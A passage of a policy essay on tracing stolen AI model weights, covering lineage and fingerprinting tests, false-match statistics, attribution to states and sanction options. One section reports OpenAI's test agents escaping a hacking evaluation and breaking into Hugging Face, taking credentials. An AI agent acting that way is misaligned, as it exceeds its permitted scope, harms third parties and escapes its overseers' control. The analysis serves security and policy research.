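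The results are better, whatever the cause. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.311 and never scored above 0.623. Pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 0.650. Pairs with a shared parent all scored at least 0.997, while the highest score for any other pair was 0.930. Half of the more than 110 pairs are copies of the others with a little random noise added, which leaves 57 original pairs, 20 of them with a shared parent.

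The new score improves on the test by Yoon and colleagues mainly in telling unrelated models from models in the same series. Given one random pair of each kind, it ranks them correctly 85% of the time, against 65.5% for the older test. An investigator looking for stolen weights cares more about separating shared-parent pairs from everything else, and both tests did that perfectly on this data. But the older test has much less room for error, because its highest score for a pair without a shared parent was 0.986.

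Chen and colleagues also tested four ways of altering a model. They compressed Qwen2.5-7B by storing each weight in 8 bits and then 4 bits (quantization), set 10% to 30% of a model's weights to zero, merged two fine-tuned models, and compared a distilled model with the model it started from. The energy score stayed at 0.999 or higher every time. This is encouraging, but they tried each change on only one or two small models.

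A second measure estimates how much someone has changed a model by measuring how far the 256 most important directions in each matrix have rotated. A score of 1 means no rotation. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a standard set of 52,000 instructions gave a score of 0.976, and using the whole set gave 0.889. Official variants from the large developers scored much lower, down to 0.184 for one version of Qwen3-4B. Once investigators have established that a suspect is derived from stolen weights, the score could help them estimate how much work the thief did afterwards. A low score doesn't show that two models are unrelated.

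### Turning similarity into a probability

Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as worse than a missed copy. Their tool, modelDNA, combines four kinds of evidence: the spread of the weights in each layer, the short lists of weights alongside the large matrices, the singular values, and a direct comparison of individual weights. For the direct comparison, it reads about half a million weights for each type of matrix from the same positions in both models and measures how closely they match. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score near 0 means no relation.

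Fingerprinting a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes and requires downloading 100 to 300 MB, compared with 15 GB for the full weights. The stored fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, so a developer could presumably give it to an outside investigator without handing over the model.

The tool then converts the four scores into a probability, using a formula fitted to examples. If it can't compute one of the scores, it fills in the value typical of unrelated models, so missing data can't create a match. It reports a match only at a probability of 90% or more and labels anything between 50% and 90% as suggestive but unresolved.

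Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose publishers had documented their parents. They scored 13 of these, including fine-tuned models, models with substantial further training and one produced by a chain of merges. The tool identified the right parent for all 13, each with a probability of at least 94%. It also gave no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, where the highest probability was 66%.

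The scoring excludes two other models. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it doesn't yet align models of different depths. It gave no verdict on the other model, a compressed copy in a format it can't fully read. Counting both as misses would make the detection rate 13 out of 15, or 87%. The tool did much better with a compressed format that it can read. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its parent in the direct comparison, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

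The percentages are less trustworthy than the ranking. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula to artificial examples, and 13 real derivatives are too few to show whether a figure such as 94% is accurate. They acknowledge this and advise users to rely on the verdicts and rankings instead.

modelDNA can also work out the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods make each new weight roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights at the same position:

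y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares α add up to 1

If one parent has a weight of 0.54 at some position, the other has 0.48, and the merged model has 0.52, the first parent's share is two-thirds. Real merges are noisier, so the tool finds the shares that fit best across half a million positions. The parents are usually fine-tuned versions of the same public model, so their weights are almost identical, which would make the estimate unstable. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the tool subtract what the parents have in common and work with the changes from each parent's training, which are far easier to tell apart.

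For the merged model NeuralPipe-7B, the recovered shares for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published layer-by-layer recipe. For another merged model, Monarch-7B, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled the result ambiguous because the fit was too noisy to rule out an ordinary fine-tuned model.

This analysis works only if the investigator can name the candidate parents, and leaving out a true parent makes the estimated shares misleading. A developer looking for its own stolen weights has at least one candidate. Few other models would have the same size and shape as a frontier model, so a thief who merged models would probably be combining several versions of the stolen one. The merged model should then still match the stolen weights, whatever each version's share.

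### Testing a model that only answers questions

If investigators can't get the suspect's weights, they have to compare its behaviour with the original model's. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) look for questions that the original model is almost equally likely to answer with either of two words.

Each question starts with an instruction to output a random word, followed by a string of 20 tokens. A search program adjusts the string until the original model is slightly more likely to answer with, say, "lion" than "tiger", and unlikely to answer with any other word. There is no particular reason for an unrelated model to share such a slight preference, but a model derived from the original often will.

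The developer prepares 300 of these questions and records which word the original model leans towards on each. The investigator then puts the same questions to the suspect model and counts how often it leans the same way. To set the threshold, Hu and colleagues ran the questions on 13 unrelated models and took the average agreement plus 1.64 standard deviations. For example, if unrelated models agreed with the original on 55% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the threshold would be about 63%.

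Some services report the probability of each word, so one query per question is enough, and checking all 300 questions takes about 14 seconds. If the service returns only text, the investigator has to ask each question about 100 times and count the answers. The resulting 30,000 queries took 28 minutes in the researchers' setup, but could be slow or conspicuous on a commercial service that limits users' queries.

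Hu and colleagues built fingerprints for five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested the fingerprints on 463 models that had been trained further and 230 that had been quantized. The table gives the range of results across the five models.

| Suspect models | Access | Derived models detected | Unrelated models wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further trained | Word probabilities | 90.3–96.7% | 0–0.6% |
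| Further trained | Text only | 86.7–96.1% | 0–1.5% |
| Quantized | Word probabilities | 87.5–95.7% | 0–0.5% |
| Quantized | Text only | 81.2–98.4% | 0–1.2% |

The test also detected 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama-3-8B. It detected 89% to 100% of the derivatives of two larger models, with 14 and 20 billion parameters, and produced no false matches. The derivatives it missed had usually lost a lot of ability. The missed derivatives of Mistral's model, for instance, scored around 20 points lower on a general knowledge test. A thief who wants a strong model would try to avoid this damage, so the misses may matter less in practice.

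These rates come mostly from public models that hobbyists and companies had modified for ordinary reasons. Those models were far smaller than the largest frontier systems, which have trillions of weights. A thief who deliberately tries to remove fingerprints can defeat some of these tests, so a suspect model that doesn't match may still have been built from stolen weights.

### How often a match would be wrong

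Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most matches can be wrong if few of the suspect models were built from the stolen weights. Suppose investigators screen 1,000 models, 2 of which were, with a test that detects 95% of derived models. On average, the test will correctly match 1.9 models and wrongly match about 10 of the other 998, so the chance that any given match is right is about 16%.

| False-positive rate | Expected false matches | Chance that a match is right |
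|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 95% |

So a government that wants 95% confidence from screening alone needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, which is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose a test produces no false matches on 300 independently trained models. If its true false-positive rate were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of that result (0.99 to the 300th power), so by the usual statistical standard it shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independently trained models. modelDNA's reference collection covers 37 foundation models, and there are probably fewer than 30,000 in the world worth comparing.

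Using many versions of the same few models doesn't solve this. Hu and colleagues tested each fingerprint on several hundred unrelated suspects, but all of them descended from four other models. If versions of one model tend to pass or fail together, a clean result on 373 of them may be little better evidence than a clean result on four. Their pass mark would also wrongly match about 5% of unrelated models if the agreement scores followed a bell curve. The observed rates were lower, but at a 5% false-match rate only about 4% of the matches in the screening example would be right.

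The same applies to modelDNA's 107 clean comparisons. They reuse a small number of models, so they aren't fully independent, and even if they were, they would only show that the rate is below about 3%.

An investigator could raise the threshold instead. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the average would give a false-positive rate of 0.01%. But 13 models are too few to show whether the curve holds that far from the average, and a higher threshold would also miss more stolen models.

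Comparing weights directly is a better way to rule out chance matches. If the weights of unrelated models behave like independent random numbers centred on zero, their similarity across half a million positions should typically be within about 0.0014 of zero. A score of 0.998 would then be practically impossible by chance, even if 30,000 models had been tested. The assumption isn't perfect. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an older test of attention weights gave Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek's supposedly independent model a score of 0.38. Even so, every pair with a shared parent scored at least 0.996 on that test. A near-perfect match on individual weights is strong evidence that the suspect model was built from the stolen ones, and the remaining doubts are mostly about mixed-up files, a shared public ancestor or a false reference copy.

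Screening is also the hardest use of a test, because any one model screened is unlikely to be stolen. If an intrusion investigation had already made it 50% likely that a particular model was stolen, a match at a 1% false-positive rate would raise that to about 99%. It therefore probably makes sense to narrow down the suspects with queries, choose among them using other evidence, and then try to obtain the weights of the few that remain. Even then, a match would link a model to the stolen weights but wouldn't identify the thief.

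### Why distilled models don't match

Tests that compare weights can't tell whether someone distilled a model, because a distiller never has the original's weights. The distiller starts training from other weights, which may come from another model or be random numbers.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1 model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it scored 0.999 against the Qwen model it started from. That score correctly identifies the source of its weights but doesn't show that R1 was the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this kind of training, called distillation, as invisible to every method that compares weights.

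In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) feed a model harmful and harmless requests, record its internal activity, and use the difference between the two averages as the fingerprint. This requires access to the model's internals. The method picked the right parent out of six families for all 76 derivatives tested, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized models. Unrelated models score close to zero, but a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's output scored 0.53 to 0.63 against four other Llama derivatives and 0.33 against a fifth that had been heavily pruned. The resemblance was weaker than for most ordinary fine-tuned versions, but this fingerprint, too, pointed to the model the distiller had started from.

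A distilled model imitates its teacher's behaviour, so comparing answers could in principle reveal the teacher. The study by Hu and colleagues doesn't show whether their questions would do this, because they counted a model as derived only if it descended from the original's weights. If distillation did cause matches, investigators couldn't be sure from queries alone that anyone had stolen the weights.

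An accused state could admit to distillation, which many people regard as less serious than theft, and claim that this explains why its model behaves like the victim's. A match based on queries might not rule that out, but a strong match on individual weights would, because training on the victim's answers doesn't reproduce billions of weights in the same positions.

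## Moving from a matching model to a named state

A match doesn't identify the thief, so a government needs more than a lineage test before it can accuse another state. To find a match, someone outside the thief's control first has to see the suspect model. Investigators then have to rule out the ways a copy can change hands without a state breaking in, link the break-in to a hacking group, and link that group to a government. The accusing government also needs evidence it can show others without revealing how it was collected.

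### Other ways a copy can travel

A state can hold a copy of the weights without having broken into anything. The developer may have licensed the model to a partner whose staff passed it on. An employee or an approved user may have posted it online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA, and then anyone could have downloaded it. Or a criminal may have stolen the weights and sold them.

Stolen weights could realistically be resold, because criminals already steal from AI companies for money and sell what they take. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found both state espionage groups and extortion gangs targeting proprietary AI models in the second quarter of 2026. One group in the researchers' report collects login credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. SecurityBrief US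 reported that the researchers also cited thefts of AI assets, including proprietary models, from healthcare, government, media and technology organisations. A state that buys stolen weights isn't innocent, but a government that accuses it of the break-in would be wrong about who stole them.

Comparing individual weights can help narrow the possibilities, because it may show which saved version of the model the suspect model is closest to. If that version existed for only two weeks, on one group of machines, investigators know where to look and roughly when. They can also rule out a partner who received only the finished model three months later. A developer could give each partner a copy with slightly different weights, so that investigators could trace a leaked copy to its source. None of this helps much if the thief took a finished version that was stored in many places.

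### Tying a break-in to a government

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers, each with its own question. The table applies these layers to a theft of weights.

| Layer | Question | Evidence in a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the thief get in and copy the files? | Access logs, malicious code, the servers that received the data |
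| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and who could have run it? | Knowledge of the developer's systems, similar break-ins elsewhere, signs of inside help |
| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Intercepted messages, informants, the political context |

Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from technical to strategic questions. Logs can show which flaw a thief exploited, but code rarely reveals a motive. Rid and Buchanan also warn that extensive technical detail doesn't make the strategic answer more certain.

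Some technical clues point to a place. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's servers were active only during working hours in Shanghai, and were off at lunchtime and on weekends. A careful thief can fake such a schedule or leave foreign-language words in its code. The most convincing published evidence came mostly from operators' mistakes. In 2014, the security firm CrowdStrike used registration records to trace a hacker's online nickname to a real name, then found his online photo album. The pictures showed military hats and a building in Shanghai that turned out to be an army unit's headquarters. An intelligence service sent to steal a frontier model would presumably be more careful, although Rid and Buchanan think that even sophisticated attackers reliably make mistakes.

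Security firms often attribute attacks without naming a government. Lee, in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, points out that a label such as "Sandworm" only groups similar activity. Naming the person, organisation or state behind it is a separate step. States can deliberately make that step harder by delegating attacks to hackers outside the government, a problem *Honing Cyber Attribution* addresses.

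A theft by an insider leaves a similar gap. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to take the possibility of inside help more seriously when an operation needed proprietary knowledge that was hard to get, and a theft from a well-guarded developer probably would need it. Catching the employee would establish how the weights were taken, but not whether the employee worked for a foreign service, for a criminal buyer or alone.

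Governments are better placed than companies to close these gaps because they can draw on sources other than the victim's computers. The American investigation known as Moonlight Maze began in 1998, after spies had copied files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Because the logs weren't enough, investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspected buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have since become better at this and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has been attributed. That is encouraging, but the number of undetected operations is unknown.

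Delay makes it especially hard to attribute weight theft to a state. Organisations tend to spend little on investigating a break-in that did no obvious damage, and copying a file does none. If a matching model turns up a year later, investigators will need logs from the time of the theft. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days could prove conclusively that the model was derived from its weights but have no way of finding out who stole them.

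The accusation that six Chinese companies distilled American models shows how far attribution can get in a favourable case. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the companies and many of the models they copied. It claims only that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than claiming that the government ordered them. Distillation also leaves far more evidence than weight theft, which might need only one successful transfer. Anthropic alone attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

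### Evidence that a government can show

Governments often keep their evidence secret to protect their sources, as the United States did at first after the attack on Sony Pictures. In April 2026, a White House memo said only that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, principally based in China, were distilling American models, as quoted in TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*.

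The accused state can exploit this silence. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to Boston 25 News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China would probably have denied the claims even if the evidence had been better. But other governments must decide whether to join a response, and they can't check a finding whose basis is secret.

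Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should generally release more detail than their instincts suggest. Detail makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts add to it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. It can also disrupt the attackers. After the security firm Mandiant published a report on a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160 days. Disruption is less useful after a weight theft because the thief keeps the copy, and publicity might prompt the thief to take the model offline before investigators have finished testing it.

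If the suspect model is public, outsiders can download it and repeat the comparison, provided that the developer gives a trusted laboratory the original weights or a fingerprint of them. But if a spy supplied the suspect copy, the accused state can say that the accuser made it. The accuser could easily have done so by slightly altering the original weights, so only people who trust its account of where the copy came from would be convinced.

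### A first guess that failed

In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They turned out to be OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it already knew that an autonomous agent system had run the attack, and its analysts had worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. But it didn't know who was responsible or which model was involved. It suggested that the model was either a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one without restrictions. The company also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

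Neither suggestion fitted. According to OpenAI, the attack came mainly from a research model it had never released, with some involvement from its GPT-5.6 Sol model running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (The Indian Express, 2026). That guess was much closer, but the company had left it out of its disclosure.

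OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the order in which the two companies worked it out:

- **July 11–13:** The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 17:** OpenAI, having read the disclosure, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **July 19:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face.
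- **July 20:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

So the attacker was identified a week after the attack ended and five days after it was disclosed. Even then, the public accounts still didn't agree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes both the credentials and the dataset in a single sequence of events.

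The answer came quickly because the attacker's owner searched its own records and volunteered what it found. Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, but that alone could also have meant that a hacker was using OpenAI's machines. A state that had stolen weights would not help like this, and it would try to hide its tracks or leave false ones. These agents had no apparent plan to do either.

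The case also weakens a common argument for blaming a state. Investigators have long treated the difficulty of an operation as a clue to who ran it. The makers of Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably needed to test it on centrifuges of the same kind, which few governments could have done. Difficulty still narrows the list of suspects when an operation needs rare equipment, but it is becoming possible for a company's test agents to acquire hacking skills by accident.

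### Putting figures on the chain

The chance of tracing a theft is the product of the chances at each step, provided that each one assumes success at the steps before it. No one has measured these chances for weight theft, so the figures here are illustrations. Suppose that, once investigators can examine the suspect model, there is a 0.95 chance that a lineage test matches it to the stolen weights. There is then a 0.8 chance that they can show theft by an intruder instead of a licence, leak or resale, and a 0.7 chance that they name the right state:

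0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53

The chance of tracing the theft is roughly even, although no single step looks hopeless. This estimate also assumes that investigators have a model to examine. If there is only a 0.3 chance that anyone outside the thief's control ever sees the model, the chance of tracing the theft falls to about 0.16.

| Step | Thief who mostly hides the model | Thief who sells or deploys it openly |
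|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can examine the model | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| A lineage test matches it | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Investigators show that it was stolen | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| They name the right state | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| **All four** | **0.16** | **0.80** |

A thief who uses the model openly is easier to trace at every step. Investigators can test the model as often as they like, and a company that sells it has an address and employees, and must explain where and when it trained the model and on what chips. The 0.85 estimate may still be too high for proving a government's involvement, since the distillation case traced the activity only as far as companies.

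The result, 0.16, equals q, the chance that a successful theft is traced and punished, only if the victim's government always acts on a correct attribution. If it didn't act on one in five, to protect its sources, q would be 0.13. Accusing the wrong state does a different kind of damage and doesn't count towards q.

Better lineage tests would hardly change the total for the thief who hides. Raising the chance of a match from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the total from 0.160 to 0.166, while doubling the chance that someone sees the model doubles it.

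### A model that stays in classified facilities

The hardest case is a state that runs the stolen model only on isolated machines, for its own intelligence officers, hackers or weapons designers, because nobody outside can download the weights or send the model questions. The state gives up the income from selling access, but that matters little if it wanted the model for military purposes.

Looking for the computers running the model is not a promising way to identify the state. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could verify agreements on AI, estimates that about a million AI chips worldwide can't be traced to an owner. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, though the study doesn't rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this many chips would need about 130 megawatts of power,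 which investigators could look for in power grid records.

These methods are aimed at large data centres, but a thief who only wants to use a model needs far less hardware. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. At the same power per chip, they would draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as seven electric kettles. If a state wanted to run hundreds of copies at once, it would still need only a few thousand chips, which could sit in an ordinary government data centre among machines doing other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images could help reveal hidden sites, but concedes that inspections would struggle against strong secrecy. Finding the right building would also not show that the stolen model was running there.

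Using the model against other countries might not expose it either. If the thief's hackers ran it in their attacks, victims would see what it did but not its weights. Hugging Face had a log of thousands of actions by OpenAI's agents and still couldn't tell which model had produced them.

Spies, defectors and careless officials are probably the most likely sources of evidence, and they might not have to smuggle out the whole model. A modelDNA fingerprint is small enough to fit on almost any storage device, although someone would first have to run the tool inside the facility. The evidence would be very hard to publish, for the same reasons as any sample from a spy.

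If there were a 5% chance each year that an insider revealed the model, the cumulative chance would take about seven years to reach the 0.3 in the table. Over the first two years, when the model's lead over its rivals is worth most, the chance of an insider revealing it would be just under 10%, and the chance of tracing the theft through the model would be about 5%.

Investigators can identify the responsible state more often if they don't depend on seeing the model. A developer that notices the break-in can start from its own logs, and an intelligence service may overhear the thieves discussing what they took. If such evidence identified the right state in one in five of the cases where the model never surfaced, it would add 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the 0.16, for a total of about 0.30. Good logs and foreign intelligence would therefore probably help more than any improvement in comparing weights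 when a state keeps the model secret.

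## Choosing a penalty and making the threat believable

Correctly naming the state that stole model weights does not deter theft unless a penalty follows. The government that traced the theft has to choose a penalty that its evidence can support and that is severe enough to deter. It also has to be willing to impose that penalty, which is hard because the penalties that hurt the thief most also tend to do the most damage to the country imposing them.

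### The responses open to a government

Many of the leading developers are American, so the U.S. government is the one most likely to have to choose a penalty. Its options differ in how much proof they require and who bears the burden.

| Response | Proof it needs | Cost to the sender | Likely weight with a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Probable cause to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial | Low, apart from the evidence that prosecutors may have to reveal | Low, unless an accused officer travels |
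| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Lost sales and some risk of retaliation | Moderate, if the state cares about the company |
| Financial sanctions | A declared emergency and a file of evidence, which can stay secret | High for firms that deal with the target | High for a company that trades abroad, low for a spy agency |
| Export controls on a whole country | None about any particular theft | Billions of dollars in lost sales | High, but it falls on the innocent too |
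| Protests and expulsions | Enough to convince officials and, ideally, allies | Low | Low by themselves |
| Covert action | Whatever satisfies the government's own leaders | Escalation, and the loss of secret access | Uncertain |

Criminal charges are easy to bring, but American courts can rarely reach the accused. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that indictments against people in China would be difficult to enforce. One exception is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom the United States accused of trying to steal jet engine secrets. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and an American judge later sentenced him to 20 years, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. An officer who steals weights remotely from his own country can avoid even the risk of arrest abroad by not travelling.

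The Entity List is a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations. Supplying them with American technology requires a licence, which the department can routinely refuse. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A near-perfect match on individual weights should help a great deal in meeting that standard. Officials might not have to prove who broke in, because running a stolen model could be enough to justify listing a company. This would help when a company claims to have bought the weights from a criminal.

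The list has gaps, though. Just Security points out that Chinese companies have used American chips in data centres abroad, and that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended that rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Financial sanctions go further. After the president declares a national emergency, the Treasury can freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. These sanctions automatically cover companies that the target owns at least half of, which makes new subsidiaries less useful for evading them. Sanctions would also hurt American businesses that now depend on Chinese models. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in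 customer support, and that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which would hurt because the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

Controls on a whole country can do the most damage. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. The country imposing the controls loses too. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*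 reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in three months from selling less advanced chips to the region.

Covert action could include breaking into the thief's computers and corrupting the stolen copy. That would come closest to undoing the theft, but a thief who kept a spare copy offline could restore the weights. The operation might also use up access that an intelligence service had spent years acquiring.

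Almost all the economic penalties fall on companies. An intelligence service doesn't openly buy American chips, and it probably doesn't keep its money in New York banks. If it steals weights and passes them to a company that sells a product, the US government can penalize the company. If it keeps them for its own hackers, the US government can only penalize businesses that had nothing to do with the theft and hope that the state behind it cares. That state may well care, but it can also tell everyone else that the penalty is ordinary trade rivalry.

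### The fall in Chinese commercial hacking

The best-known attempt to make a state stop stealing from companies began in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged the five Chinese army officers whose servers had been active during Shanghai office hours. The officers' alleged targets included nuclear power, steel, aluminium and solar panel firms. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the officers has stood trial.

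The more serious threat came in April 2015, when President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people who stole trade secrets by hacking, and of companies that knowingly profited. That summer, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping was due to visit, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. A senior Chinese security official flew to Washington for talks. On September 25, the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. Obama never had to impose the sanctions on Chinese companies.

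Break-ins then seemed to become much rarer. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that the number it attributed to groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But its rival CrowdStrike had seen hackers linked to the Chinese government trying to get into American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

The count covers only break-ins that somebody noticed, so the hackers may have gotten better at hiding, but that alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the true number of break-ins had stayed the same, the share that FireEye noticed would have had to drop to a tenth of what it was. If that share had halved, the true number would still have fallen by 80%.

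The cause of the decline is harder to establish. FireEye found that it began in the middle of 2014, over a year before the understanding. That timing fits the indictment quite well, but it also fits the publicity about Chinese army hackers that had begun in 2013. Xi was also reorganising the army and rooting out corruption in it, and officers who hacked foreign companies for private profit were an obvious target. FireEye credited a mixture of these reforms, public exposure and American pressure. The threat of sanctions probably helped to secure the promise, and the promise probably gave Xi another reason to control his hackers, but no one can say how much of the 90% decline the promise caused.

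The improvement didn't last. Much of the hacking appears to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were better at it. In November 2018, a senior National Security Agency official said that China was violating the understanding, and the next month prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies on the ministry's behalf. By then the United States had put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods a year, partly over technology theft. If China was going to be punished anyway, it had less to gain from restraint.

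The 2015 understanding also left out ordinary espionage, because the United States had no intention of giving that up. It covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a state that stole a frontier model for its military hackers could say, with some justification, that it had never promised not to.

### The campaign against distillation

A newer test concerns distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had been harvesting answers from its models too.

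The White House followed on April 23 with a memo on distillation, known as NSTM-4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the memo committed the administration to share information with developers, help them develop better defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo itself imposed no measures. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

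The threats became more specific over the summer. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes a July 23 post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies. They went well beyond Anthropic's accusation by claiming that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it.

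China rejected the advisory in public, but its officials had been a little more flexible in private, judging by an American official's account of the Chengdu meetings to Reuters. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. Moonshot denied that distillation had produced the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

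### What H.R. 8283 would do

Two House Republicans introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a version one sponsor offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, sets out the following procedure.

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department determines which foreign companies have extracted capabilities from closed American models without permission.
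2. Within 210 days, it reports to Congress. It also publishes a list of attackers on its website.
3. By the same deadline, a committee of several agencies votes on whether to put on the Entity List any company that the department has caught since completing the assessment.
4. The president may freeze the assets of any foreign company that the department has identified, but doesn't have to.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the bill's cost at $35 million through 2031, far less than the tens of billions that secure data centres might cost.

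The vote in the third step covers only new attacks, so a company that stops in time can avoid it. This is sensible because a threat works best when the target can escape it by behaving well. The definition of an attack seems a shaky basis for federal sanctions, though. Breaking terms of service that prohibit training other models counts as an attack even without fraud, and the company that wrote the terms can change them whenever it likes.

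Despite its title, the bill may not cover the theft of weights. Its opening statement lists weights among the things foreign companies mustn't acquire, but its definition of an attack is about unauthorised querying. A spy who copied the weights from a server without querying the model would arguably fall outside that definition. Obama's 2015 order on hacking would probably fit that spy much better, so the government doesn't need this bill to punish weight theft.

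### The position in December 2026

H.R. 8283 had not become law by early December. Its best remaining chance was the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on AI chips to the defence bill, according to Eastland, who doesn't mention H.R. 8283. The final text wasn't out, so H.R. 8283 could still have been in it. If it is left out, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. The newer AI Cyber Defense Act, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have a government standards agency write voluntary standards against distillation.

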